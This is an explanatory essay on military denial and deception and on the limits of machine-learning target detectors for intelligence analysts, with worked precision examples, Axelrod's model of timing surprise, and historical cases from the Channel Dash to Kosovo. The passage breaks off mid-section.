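# Enemy deception and machine detectors that intelligence analysts cannot question

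## What are denial and deception, and what does an analyst see when a machine reports a target?

Denial and deception are the two ways a state or an armed group can interfere with what an opponent's intelligence services learn about it. A commander practises denial when he drives his missile launchers under trees before a satellite passes overhead, and deception when he parks inflatable launchers in an open field. An analyst on the other side has to work out from photographs, radar images, intercepted signals and other reports what the commander has and what he means to do with it. Software now searches many of those images and marks the likely targets before the analyst sees them.

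Bruce (2020), an officer who worked on countering foreign deception in the 1980s and 1990s, defines denial and deception in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Denial covers activities meant to eliminate, impair, degrade or neutralise the collection of intelligence by human agents or technical sensors. Deception manipulates collection, analysis or public opinion by putting false, misleading "or even true but tailored" information into intelligence channels to influence what analysts conclude or what their readers believe.

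A deceiver can mislead without fakes, using information that is "true but tailored." A real launcher left in plain view at one end of the country can draw attention away from twenty others. Denial and deception must also be intentional, so a cloud that covers a launcher is not denial. A decoy is an object or signal that somebody made to pass for a real target, which excludes a farm truck that happens to resemble a launcher.

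Denial and deception are often used at the same site. Bruce describes the deep bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, where the Soviet leadership would have gone in wartime. The builders concealed the bunkers underground and made the visible part look like a research and development facility. A US Air Force group worked out the site's purpose in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of imagery and following up details that did not fit.

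### Deception that misleads and deception that confuses

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a CIA-funded study at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides deception into two types by its effect on the victim. Misleading deception reduces the victim's uncertainty by making one wrong answer attractive. Ambiguity-increasing deception keeps several answers plausible, so that the victim waits for more information or spreads his forces thin. The study uses "deception" more broadly than Bruce does, putting secrecy and camouflage at its core, while he classes them as denial.

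Their strongest example of misleading is the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany could not hide the build-up on the border, so it passed it off as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain and relied on Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Daniel and Herbig quote the historian Barton Whaley, who judged that this left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." The Allied deception plan Bodyguard, by contrast, threatened landings in Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Some threats convinced the Germans more than others did, but together they helped to hold troops in Norway and the Balkans whom the Germans needed in France. In Plan Barclay, which provided cover for the 1943 invasion of Sicily, the British also created confusion about timing by staging two postponements of invasions they never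 intended to launch.

A deception can both mislead and confuse. Fortitude South, the plan to convince the Germans that the Allies would invade at Calais instead of Normandy, mostly succeeded, and strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after D-Day. But Daniel and Herbig place it only about three quarters of the way from confusion to pure misdirection, because German commanders kept defending other parts of the coast. They think a misleading deception tends to become a confusing one when the victim delays making the choice the deceiver wants.

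They also separate three aims that a deceiver has to achieve in order: the victim believes something false, he acts on it, and the deceiver gains from the action. Fooling software with a decoy does not achieve even the first aim, because a person still has to believe the report. What that person can see and ask therefore matters a great deal.

### How a detector turns an image into a report

A detector is a trained model that reports whether, and where, a given kind of target appears in sensor data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that draws intelligence from imagery and map data, runs many of them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, summarized the process in remarks published in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, saying that people label the objects in a large body of data, a model is trained on the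 labelled data, and the model then processes new data to produce "detections that we, as humans, can use."

An image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The model performs a long chain of simple arithmetic on those numbers, using millions of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in images in which people have marked the launchers, compares the model's output with the marks, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down a rule such as "a launcher has four axles and a long tube on top". The weights come to reflect whatever separated launchers from everything else in the training images, which may include coincidences. If most of the training launchers stood on concrete, concrete alone may raise the output.

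Given a new image, the model computes a score for each of many candidate patches, usually a number between 0 and 1. The software drops every patch that scores below a threshold set by the operator, say 0.6, and merges the remaining patches that overlap. It passes on the results as reports, each with a label, coordinates and a score, such as "launcher" at a given location with a score of 0.91.

A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that a launcher is there only if someone has checked past reports with scores near 0.91 and found that about 91 in 100 were right. Even then, this holds only for images like the ones checked.

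A detector can raise a false alarm, which is a report with no real target behind it, or it can miss a real target. Both errors can occur without an enemy. In an article on NGA's plans, the Russian technology site ixbt.com (2026) pointed out that when the viewing angle, light, sensor calibration or atmosphere varies between satellite passes, a model cannot distinguish a real change on the ground from an artefact of the picture. This causes false alarms and misses, and analysts trust the system less.

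### A worked example with an honest target

Suppose a detector searches 1,000 sites, 50 of which hold a real launcher, and nobody is trying to fool it. It finds 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm at 2% of the other 950 sites. The analyst receives 45 correct reports and 19 false ones, and five launchers go unreported. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 45 out of 64, or about 70%.

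These figures sound very different, but they all describe the same detector. It is right about 976 of the 1,000 sites, an accuracy of 97.6%. A detector that never reported a target would score 95% on the same test. An analyst holding one of the 64 reports should care about the 70%, the share of those reports that are correct.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The strict and loose settings below use invented but plausible rates for the same 1,000 sites:

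| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (finds 70%, 0.4% false alarms) | 35 | 15 | 4 | 90% |
| Baseline (finds 90%, 2% false alarms) | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Loose (finds 98%, 8% false alarms) | 49 | 1 | 76 | 39% |

An agency that has to warn of an attack will lean towards the loose setting, even though it takes more of its analysts' time. One choosing targets for a strike should lean towards the strict setting. A detector's quoted precision therefore means little unless the threshold is also given.

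Precision also depends on how common the target is. If *b* is the share of sites that hold a launcher, *r* the share of launchers that the detector finds and *f* its false-alarm rate on the rest, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 5%, this gives the 70% above. In a region where only 5 sites in 1,000 hold launchers, the same detector at the same threshold gives 18%.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, works through the same arithmetic with a human as the detector. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance flight at twilight during the Vietnam War, and the pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests, he has identified such aircraft correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, he would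 correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian aircraft and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese aircraft for Cambodian, so his "Cambodian" reports would be right 12 times in 29, or 41%. Heuer's point was that people commonly put the probability that the fighter was Cambodian at 80%, because they ignore the proportion of Vietnamese fighters in the area.

The testers showed the pilot equal numbers of Vietnamese and Cambodian aircraft, and on that mix his "Cambodian" reports would be right 80% of the time. His eyesight was just as good over Cambodia, but the mix of aircraft was different. A detector's track record (its measured accuracy on past cases whose truth is known) depends on the mix of those cases, and an opponent who plants decoys deliberately changes the mix the detector faces.

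### Asking the interpreter

On the morning of 16 October 1962, photo interpreters showed President Kennedy pictures of Cuba that a U-2 spy plane had taken two days earlier. Kennedy asked how they could tell that the objects were medium-range ballistic missiles. Arthur Lundahl, the director of the National Photographic Interpretation Center, answered, "The length, sir." History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* reconstructs the exchange from the White House tapes.

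The missile specialist Sidney Graybeal then explained the reasoning, as recorded in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962). The Americans knew of a Soviet missile about 68 feet long with a range of about 630 to 700 miles, and of another, 73 feet long, that could fly about 1,100 miles. The objects in Cuba measured 67 or 68 feet. That matched the shorter missile, but if the nose cones were off, the full length would fit the longer one. Kennedy therefore heard both the basis for the identification and the one unknown that could change it.

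He also heard what the interpreters did not know. Lundahl conceded that his analysts had never seen an installation of this kind, not even in the Soviet Union. When the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked whether a hardened site near Havana might store nuclear warheads, Lundahl replied that "from photos alone I cannot attest to that." In a later interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Graybeal drew the lesson that it is as important to say what you don't know as what you do.

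People do not always know what swayed them, and an interpreter may well offer a tidy reason for what began as a hunch. The answer is useful because somebody else can check it. Another interpreter can measure the trailers again. A sceptic can point out that a canvas cover over a wooden frame might also be 67 feet long, and ask what else in the picture a fake would have had to reproduce.

### What "cannot question" means

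A detector working on the same photographs might have returned "missile trailer, 0.93" fourteen times. An analyst may be unable to question these reports for any of several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes the model's workings are unreadable. An engineer may have every weight and be able to repeat the calculation exactly, yet see only millions of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a reason such as "because of the length". Even with permission to inspect the model, someone still has to find a way to translate the arithmetic into reasons.

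Sometimes an analyst can't learn much about a model even though other people could. The company that built it may keep the training data secret, or the agency may classify the data. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the agency's aims, sharing "data, models, and detections" with partners for use in their own tools. A partner who gets all three can test the model, for instance by masking part of an image and running the model again to see whether the score falls. A partner who gets only the detections sees a location on a map and can't run such tests.

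Sometimes the interface limits what an analyst can learn about a detection. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System as fusing sensor and intelligence feeds into a single interface in which users identify targets and weigh responses. If such an interface shows only a marker and a score, the analyst will get no explanation beyond the score, however much the engineers know.

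The labels that agencies attach to machine products address a related problem. Whitworth told a conference in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, that NGA now frames such products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A matrix on the frame shows whether a machine read the image or only sent out the result. He wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could "assess and possibly ask additional questions." NGA would not release the full text of the disclosures, so they may contain more than he described. As he described them, they show that no person looked at the image but don't explain why the model reported a target.

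The analyst can still open the image and look. This is a useful check when the picture is sharp and there are few reports. It is weaker when the data is a radar return that most people cannot read by eye, or when reports arrive faster than anyone can open them, which is the problem that led agencies to use detectors.

### Three kinds of explanation

Engineers have tried to give the analyst something closer to Lundahl's answer by having the system explain its reports. An explanation here is anything the system shows alongside a report to indicate why the detector made it. Whether explanations help people notice a manipulated detection has to be tested by experiment, but the main kinds are easy to describe using the example report "launcher, 0.91".

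A saliency map is an overlay on the image that marks the parts with the most influence on the score. Software can compute one by covering each small patch in turn and recording how far the score drops, or by calculating how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Ideally, the overlay highlights the launcher's long tube. If it highlights the concrete beside the vehicle instead, the analyst has reason to doubt the detection. But even when it highlights the tube, it does not show what about the tube mattered, so a wooden tube and a steel one could produce the same overlay.

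Similar examples are labelled past images that the model represents much like the new one. The model turns every image into a long list of numbers, and the software retrieves the labelled images whose lists are closest to the new image's. The analyst might see three confirmed launchers from earlier years, photographed on similar pads at a similar angle, and can judge whether the new object resembles them. If the closest images are fuel trucks, he has reason to doubt the report.

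A written reason is a sentence or two of text, such as "Eight-wheeled vehicle, about 12 metres long, with a cylindrical canister, next to a shelter." It is the closest in form to what Kennedy heard, and the analyst can check each part of it against the picture. But a model writes this text, and in some systems it is a different model from the one that made the detection. The text can describe a launcher accurately even if it has no connection with whatever produced the 0.91.

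## Why can a good track record fail against a target that wants to deceive?

An analyst who cannot get a reason for "launcher, 0.91" can still ask how often such reports have been right. This is how people decide to trust most things they do not understand, such as aspirin and autopilots. About 70% of the reports from the detector that searched 1,000 sites were right.

A detector's track record describes past cases. An analyst who uses it to judge today's report assumes that launchers and empty sites still look as they did, and that about the same share of sites holds a launcher. Snow, a new camera or a new region can make these assumptions false by accident, but a deceiver deliberately chooses the changes that hurt the detector most and when to make them.

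*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods ignore the possibility of an adversary, because they assume that whatever produces the data is independent of the person analysing it. The paper named spam filtering, fraud detection, surveillance and counter-terrorism as fields where this is false. A model's performance there can fall quickly once people start using it, because the adversary learns to defeat it. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, gives an example from banking in which fraudsters learn that one huge transaction tends to raise an alarm, so they switch to smaller and more frequent ones. A model that caught most of last year's fraud may miss these.

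### The same detector with decoys and camouflage

Suppose the opponent sets up 100 decoys at new sites, and the detector reports 80% of them as launchers. He also camouflages half of his 50 real launchers, and the detector finds only 30% of those. Nothing else changes.

| | Real launchers reported | Ordinary false alarms | Decoys reported | Launchers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
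| Honest target | 45 | 19 | 0 | 5 | 70% |
| 100 decoys | 45 | 19 | 80 | 5 | 31% (45 of 144) |
| Decoys and camouflage | 30 | 19 | 80 | 20 | 23% (30 of 129) |

The detector's weights and threshold have not changed, so if the agency reruns the old test, it will get 70% again. But an analyst who applies that 70% to the 144 reports in the second row will conclude that about 100 of them are launchers, when only 45 are.

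The decoys make the detector's alarms less reliable by raising the false-alarm rate at sites without a launcher from 2% to more than 9%. The share of sites holding a launcher has barely changed, from 5% to 4.5%. When only that share changes, an analyst who roughly knows the new share can correct for it, as Heuer did with the Cambodian fighters. But he cannot estimate the new false-alarm rate from the old record, because none of the sites without a launcher in the test held a decoy.

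Raising the threshold helps less once there are decoys. At the strict threshold, the detector found 35 launchers with 4 false alarms, a precision of 90%. If 60 of the 100 decoys also score above that threshold, precision falls to 35 out of 99, or 35%. A threshold cannot separate good decoys from real launchers because both get high scores for the same reasons.

### Saving a trick for the day that matters

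If an enemy used decoys every month, the detector's errors would soon show up in its track record, and the agency would learn to discount its reports. An enemy who expects this has a reason to hold his best decoys back.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied that choice in general form. Double agents, cracked codes and sudden changes in routine all make surprise possible, but using one of them usually risks revealing it. The owner has to decide when to take the risk and when to save the resource for a more important event. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, later adapted the model to attacks on computer systems. Their version has five main variables:

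- The stakes *s* are what success would be worth now. The owner knows today's stakes, but about the future he knows only how often each level comes up.
- Stealth *S* is the chance that the resource will still work next period if he uses it now.
- Persistence *P* is the chance that it will still work next period if he leaves it unused.
- The discount factor *w* is what a gain next period is worth today, so 0.95 means 5% less.
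- The threshold *T* is the lowest level of stakes at which he will use the resource. It is the only one of the five that he chooses.

Let *p* be the chance that the stakes reach *T* in a given period, and *G* the average gain when they do. If he uses the resource, he gets *G* plus whatever value survives. If he doesn't, he keeps its discounted value, provided that it persists. The value *V* of the resource is therefore

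*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*,

which gives

*V* = *pG* / (1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)).

The best threshold is the one that maximizes *V*. Axelrod proved that no other kind of rule does better than a threshold in a model of this type, but he also showed that this need not hold in a broader class of models.

High persistence raises the best threshold for using a resource, and high stealth lowers it. Axelrod and Iliev worked through a case where the roll of a die sets the stakes, the discount factor is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. They found that an owner whose resource has a 10% chance of lasting while unused should use it on any roll. If it is certain to last while unused, he should wait for a four or better. He should wait longer the more the rare events outweigh the common ones, but he can also wait too long. In the die game of the 1979 article, where waiting costs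 money, a player who takes the first roll makes $7 on average, one who waits for a three or better makes $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3.

Suppose the resource is a new type of decoy that works once (*S* = 0) and stays usable as long as nobody sees it (*P* = 1). Each month the stakes are 1 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, say on the eve of an attack. The monthly discount factor is 0.95. If the deceiver waits for an important month, the decoy is worth 2 / 0.145, or about 13.8. In an ordinary month, keeping it is worth 0.95 × 13.8, or about 13, while using it at once is worth 1. So he waits, and the detector goes an average of nine months without being deceived before the month in which it fails.

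I varied one assumption at a time to see how easily this result breaks, and it turns out to be hard to break:

| Assumption | Value in the example | The deceiver still waits if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per month that an unused trick stops working | 0% | below about 64% |
| Chance that using the trick once ruins it | 100% | above about 3% |
| Monthly cost of keeping the trick ready | 0 | below about 1.75 |
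| Stakes in an important month | 20 | above about 1.5 |

Over nine months without deception, an agency collects 576 reports, of which 405 are correct. That is a precision of 70%, with a margin of error of under four points. In the tenth month, when the enemy deploys the 100 decoys, precision is 31%. Precision over all ten months is still 62%, which looks like a mild dip, but it is 43% when each month is weighted by its stakes.

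Axelrod concluded from his model that leaders may be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. Their confidence comes from ordinary months, when the opponent had no reason to use his best tricks, and it grows with every month that passes. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn defenders that an attacker may be waiting, so his behavior at low or moderate stakes is a poor guide to what he could do.

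Deception may become easier as observation gets better, because an army gains nothing by breaking a habit that nobody has been watching. A government that photographs a missile base every day will come to rely on what it usually sees there, and an enemy can exploit that reliance with a sudden change. A detector that reads every image of every base gives an agency many more such habits to rely on.

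The same reasoning suggests that spam and fraud are a poor guide to military deception. Axelrod and Iliev note that a criminal exploiting stolen credit cards faces roughly constant stakes, so the best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible. The bank therefore sees its fraud model's accuracy fall and can retrain it. A state preparing for one decisive week has strong reason not to fool the detector until then, so analysts would see no earlier drop in accuracy.

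*Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024), a more recent formal model of spying, adds an observer that learns. A state learns about foreign agents from what they did in earlier periods, and the agents can moderate their activity to make discovery less likely. The state therefore cannot tell from the record alone whether agents who behaved mildly have modest aims or know they are being watched. The article is about when a government should act against spies, so it bears on detectors only by analogy.

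### How a deceiver learns what a sensor notices

A trick is worth saving only if the deceiver has reason to think it will work. *Deception Maxims* (1980), a study for the CIA's Office of Research and Development, set out ten rules that, as Bruce notes, grew out of the experience of deception planners. One adopts Axelrod's result that a planner should sometimes hold deception assets back for a better occasion, although keeping them costs money and some will go to waste. Another is that a deception is more likely to succeed when the deceiver gets accurate information about how the target is reacting. In the Second World War, the British could read German messages and see which British false reports the Germans believed.

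An enemy can learn some things about a sensor without a secret source. Satellites pass overhead at predictable times, and Bruce lists scheduling activity between passes among the standard ways to weaken imagery. Enemies learn other things from spies. In 1982 and 1983 a team from three US agencies examined several espionage cases, including those of William Kampiles of the CIA and Geoffrey Prime of the British signals agency GCHQ, to see what they had given away about American satellites. US intelligence soon afterwards set up a committee to study denial and deception. The committee assumed that the Soviet Union already understood the ordinary collection systems through espionage and press leaks, so it pressed for new ones under tighter secrecy.

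The 1998 national intelligence estimate assessed denial and deception by the countries that were the highest US priorities. According to Bruce, one of its key insights was that foreign knowledge of US intelligence was growing and that governments used it to develop countermeasures that defeated collection. A sensor's track record then becomes a worse guide to its performance even if the sensor stays the same, because the people it watches know more about it each year.

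A deceiver may not need perfect knowledge of a detector to get past it. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, criticized earlier work for unrealistically assuming that the adversary had such knowledge. For a simple class of models, which add up weighted evidence, it gave efficient ways for him to learn enough to evade them and demonstrated these on real spam data. A spammer can easily test a filter by sending himself a message and seeing whether it arrives. A missile commander rarely sees what an enemy's detector reported, so he has to infer it from what the enemy does next, such as bombing a decoy or protesting about a site the commander had thought well hidden.

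The detector's owner therefore also faces a version of Axelrod's problem. Each time he visibly acts on a report, he risks showing the other side what the detector can find, but if he never acts on one, the detector is useless to him. Sharing detections with partners, as NGA intends to do, also increases the number of people an opponent might learn from.

The detector's opacity is a bigger problem for the analyst than for the deceiver. The deceiver can exploit a shape that produces a high score without knowing why it does, but the analyst needs the reason. Without it, he cannot tell whether a report is based on something hard to fake, such as the marks a launcher's weight leaves in soft ground, or something easy to fake, such as its outline.

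### Where the argument from adaptation runs out

A track record can still be useful against some opponents, because real deceivers are less capable and less patient than the one in the example.

Deceivers make mistakes. Bruce writes that when Libya staged a fire at its Rabta chemical weapons plant in 1990, the burn marks on the walls were paint and the smoke came from burning tyres, and an analyst newly trained in deception worked out that the plant was intact. Governments also use good tricks too early. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not apply the same pressure again. According to Axelrod and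 Iliev's model, China should have waited for much higher stakes. They add that second-guessing a nation's choice is always problematic. The case shows at least that an observer cannot count on the model to predict when an opponent will act.

An enemy can also deceive in peacetime. Axelrod, crediting William Harris, notes that important events come far apart in peacetime, so a means of deception that may go stale loses more of its value between them. Its owner may do better to use it at once, for instance to influence what weapons the other side buys. "Nine honest months" is an average in a simple example, so it is not a reason to trust reports in peacetime.

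Deception also costs money, and each additional batch of decoys lowers the detector's precision by less. The first 100 cut it from 70% to 31%, the second 100 to 20%, and the third 100 to 15%. The opponent has to build, move and guard them all, and keep them looking like launchers for as long as the other side is watching.

Deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, such as additional sensors. *Deception Maxims* calls this principle Jones's Lemma, after R. V. Jones, the British scientist who worked on countermeasures to German air attacks and defences in the Second World War. By the same lemma, within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe him.

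Both halves show up in the launcher example. Add a heat sensor that, like the image detector, finds 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm at 2% of ordinary sites, and count only the sites that both report. Assume that their errors are independent. Against an honest target, about 41 launchers and almost no false alarms pass both tests, so precision is 99%. Now bring back the 100 decoys:

| | Launchers passing both | Decoys passing both | Precision |
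|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys fool the heat sensor 30% of the time | 41 | 24 | 62% |
| Decoys fool the heat sensor 80% of the time | 41 | 64 | 39% |

In the first row, adding the second sensor doubles precision from 31% to 62%. In the second row, the deceiver has paid for decoys that also give off heat, and precision is only 39%. That is still better than one sensor alone, but the analyst's estimate is further from the truth because he sees two independent sensors agree, which in the past meant a launcher 99 times in 100. Two detectors using the same photograph would be worse still, since a decoy that fools one will often fool the other.

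Changing the detector also helps because it can ruin the deceiver's trick while he waits to use it. Under the assumptions in the table, occasional retraining probably will not provoke him into using the trick early, since he keeps waiting unless the monthly chance of losing it is about 64% or more. If an unused trick has a 10% chance each month of ceasing to work, the chance that it still works when the important month comes falls from certainty to about 53%, though the agency would not know if it had escaped a deception this way.

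Past accuracy is much more informative when the opponent was already trying to deceive. If he puts out 100 decoys every month because he has no reason to save them, the agency will measure a precision of 31%, which is a fair forecast of next month. That is low, but an analyst can still plan on checking about three reports for each launcher. A detector's record from a long war against an enemy using everything he has is a better guide than one from years of peace, even if the peacetime figure is far higher. A test against decoys the agency sets up itself is also a better guide than a peacetime record, but it shows only how the detector copes with those decoys, not with the ones the opponent has held back.

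All of this depends on somebody later finding out the truth. If nobody discovers that the 80 reported decoys are fakes, the agency will record them as launchers and the detector's measured precision will be 125 out of 144, or 87%, so the deception will have improved its record. Under the assumptions in the table, tricks with less than about a 3% chance of exposure are also worth using every month, so the least visible deceptions are the most likely to be in the record already.

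An analyst who suspected a trick behind every report would throw away a great deal of true information. Bruce accepts as reasonable the argument that major deception is always improbable, though he wants more resources for countering it. Axelrod cites the sociologist Erving Goffman's remark that when the stakes are high enough it can seem that nothing ought to be trusted, and replies that even then something has to be. He also notes that the stakes depend on whether a resource fits the event, so a trick for hiding tanks is of little use in an air battle. An analyst can likewise ask what the opponent would gain this week if a detector's report were wrong, and whether the opponent has had a comparable reason to fake one before.

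## How were cameras, radars and their interpreters deceived before machine learning?

In February 1942 Germany had a strong reason to fool one set of radars for a single morning. The battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* lay at Brest, on France's Atlantic coast, where British aircraft kept bombing them. Hitler wanted them back in Germany and chose to send them through the English Channel instead of by the longer route north of Britain. Byford's *'Executive Fuller!'*, a study of the RAF's part in the affair, attributes this choice largely to Hitler's intuition that the British high command would react too slowly if surprised.

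### The ships that left Brest

On 3 February the Admiralty correctly predicted that the ships would break out soon and come up the Channel, but it wrongly expected them to pass in darkness. Coastal Command therefore flew its radar search aircraft from dusk to dawn, and nobody expected much from Fighter Command's daylight patrols. The Germans left Brest on the night of 11 February, when their departure was easiest to hide, and accepted that they would pass Dover in daylight under a heavy fighter escort.

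A British submarine and several patrol aircraft were watching for this departure but missed it. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) attributes this to chance timing and equipment failure, so what looks like German skill was partly luck.

A radar sends out radio pulses and listens for echoes, and a jammer broadcasts noise on the same wavelength to drown out a ship's echo. This is denial, and it can give itself away, because an operator whose screen suddenly fills with noise will suspect that someone is hiding something. In the best-known account of how the Germans jammed Britain's coastal radars, they avoided suspicion by lengthening the jamming a little each day, until British operators blamed the weather.

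Byford gives a similar account. General Martini, who ran the Luftwaffe's communications, made the jamming longer and stronger over two weeks, and British watch officers who found the noise suspicious became known as "scaremongers". The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* gives the build-up as three days. Either way, the method relies on people comparing today's screen with yesterday's. If noise grows by a tenth each day, it is nearly four times as strong after a fortnight, but officers see only a small change from one day to the next.

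Some German records fit this story badly. On 5 February the navy's western command told the Luftwaffe that the British recognised every use of jamming at once. It wanted the jammers kept off until the ships reached Fécamp, in Normandy, and then started abruptly. The next day the two services agreed to do this in the Strait of Dover. The exchange is on Ghost Bombers, a website that reproduces wartime documents from both sides. Jamming could still have built up more quietly beforehand, and the RAF's account also describes low-power jamming that grew from early February. But the naval planners evidently weren't relying on operators having got used to the noise, so gradual conditioning probably deserves less credit than it usually gets.

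British officials who met at the Air Ministry on 23 February noted that the jamming had lasted from 09.30 to 19.30. They thought it better than earlier jamming, but still not "a very good attempt". According to the minutes on Ghost Bombers, it had affected every type of radar except those with wavelengths of 10 and 50 centimetres.

One of the radars it did not affect, a new 10-centimetre Type 271, stood at Swingate on the cliffs above Dover. It picked up objects moving north-east at 25 knots, which the British at first took for air-sea rescue aircraft. Squadron Leader Bill Igoe, the senior controller at Biggin Hill, came on duty later that morning knowing that the ships might sail any day. He saw that 25 knots was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for aircraft, but about right for the warships. He warned his headquarters and sent up two Spitfires, whose pilots reported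 a flotilla of enemy ships. Two other Spitfire pilots, on a different mission, recognised two of the big ships and reported them after landing at 11.09.

Most of the radars recorded noise, but one recorded the ships correctly and people mislabelled its plots. The German navy later claimed that its jamming had hidden the formation for about two and a half hours within radar range. That claim overstates the effect of the jamming if a radar at Dover was tracking the ships while somebody called them aircraft.

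All three ships reached Germany even though the deception had been exposed. The British had guarded their plan to stop them, codenamed Fuller, so closely that many aircrew took off without knowing their mission. The acting head of Bomber Command had also withdrawn 200 of the 300 bombers set aside for the plan, without telling the navy, the Air Ministry or the other RAF commands.

### The research sites outside Moscow

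The ships needed to go unrecognised for only a day, but a building's disguise has to last for years. The Soviet Union began building its deep command bunkers in the late 1940s, and the ones near Chekhov and Sharapovo passed as research sites until the early 1980s. American satellites accurately photographed what was on the surface. Interpreters recognise a type of site by its signature, the visible features that such sites usually share. These two had the signature of a research site, so interpreters identified them as research sites and could have pointed to the buildings to explain why.

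The US Air Force team that exposed them, the Special Studies Group, had the job of looking for Soviet concealment around places that American war planners might want to strike. It studied its ten years of imagery using two methods that Bruce calls anomaly detection and change comparison. In the first, an analyst works out what a research site should look like and searches for anything that does not belong. In the second, the analyst compares pictures of the same place from different dates and asks whether each change makes sense.

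Suppose a research institute carts away earth for ten years although no new building goes up. Any one photograph shows a lorry and a heap of soil, which is normal. From the whole series, an analyst can infer that there is a large hole and start looking for its entrance. To defeat this check, the builder would have to make every photograph from those ten years fit his cover story, including photographs he does not know about.

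The group also had reason to expect a disguise. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA, had supplied at least two documents describing the Soviet army's official practice of concealing its mobile missiles. An interpreter who saw only the photograph of a research institute had no particular reason to suspect that it was disguised.

A detector trained on the interpreters' labels would have repeated their mistake. Those labels marked both bunkers as research sites, so the detector would have learned to classify similar buildings as research sites and given them high scores. Both answers would have been counted as correct in its track record. This could happen without any flaw in the model, because a disguise that fools the people who write the labels also puts errors in the training data.

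### The fire at Rabta

Libya's deception at Rabta had to work for a much shorter time. In March 1990 the United States was accusing Libya of making poison gas at the plant and would not rule out military action. Then smoke rose over the site, and overhead pictures showed what looked like burn marks on the walls. The smoke came from burning tyres and the marks were paint, but American officials at first thought a fire had badly damaged the plant.

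The conclusion was reasonable. Chemical plants do catch fire, Libya had enemies who might have set one, and a burnt-out Rabta would have solved a problem for Washington without an air strike. The evidence in the pictures was largely genuine, since there was smoke and the walls were dark. The mistake was to infer that the plant itself was burning because something at the site was.

A second sensor might not have helped. Burning tyres give off real heat as well as real smoke, so a heat sensor's readings would have matched the camera image, as they did with the heated decoys in the launcher example.

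The analyst's recent training in deception probably did more to expose the fire than any feature of the pictures. Someone who considers that a fire might be staged will check for the effects of a real one, which should have damaged the roof or buckled something, and should have stopped the plant from working. Smoke and dark walls don't distinguish a real fire from a staged one, because anyone staging a fire would be sure to supply both.

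### The quiet desert at Pokhran

India hid its 1998 nuclear tests mainly by leaving little to see. In late 1995, American satellites had photographed activity at the Pokhran test range in the Rajasthan desert. American diplomats confronted the Indian government, and no test followed. The surveillance had worked, but the confrontation also taught the Indians roughly which of their preparations were visible from above.

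A coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in March 1998 and decided to test nuclear weapons. According to later accounts by Indian participants, the engineers did much of the work at night and returned their vehicles to the usual places before morning, and visiting scientists wore army uniforms. The satellites therefore recorded the usual low level of activity at a military range, and analysts in Washington concluded that no test was imminent. India exploded five devices on 11 and 13 May. The Americans learned of the first tests when the Indian prime minister announced them.

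CIA director George Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. That June, Jeremiah told reporters that much of the blame lay with officials and analysts' assumption that the BJP would behave as Americans would in its place, weighing the sanctions and backing off. Yet the party had campaigned on a promise to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. He also said that the agencies were collecting more imagery than their staff could interpret.

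Press reports at the time also said that pictures taken in the last hours did show signs of preparation, but that analysts got to them too late because nobody had put them on alert. If so, people's expectations delayed the discovery by determining which evidence they looked at first.

A machine detector might have done better here, because assumptions about how Indian politicians weigh sanctions would not have influenced it, and it would have examined the last pass before a test as carefully as any other. But it would have needed past examples of test preparations to learn from, and India had tested only once before, in 1974. A detector trained on the 1995 pictures would have learned to look for the signs that had exposed the preparations that year, which were exactly the signs India's engineers were working to remove.

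### Counting tanks in Kosovo

From March to June 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces, many of them in Kosovo. Most pilots stayed above about 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and they identified vehicles by eye or on a targeting screen. The Yugoslav army hid real vehicles in woods and villages, and set out dummy tanks and guns where pilots would see them. Pilots reported hitting what they saw, and often had cockpit video to support their reports.

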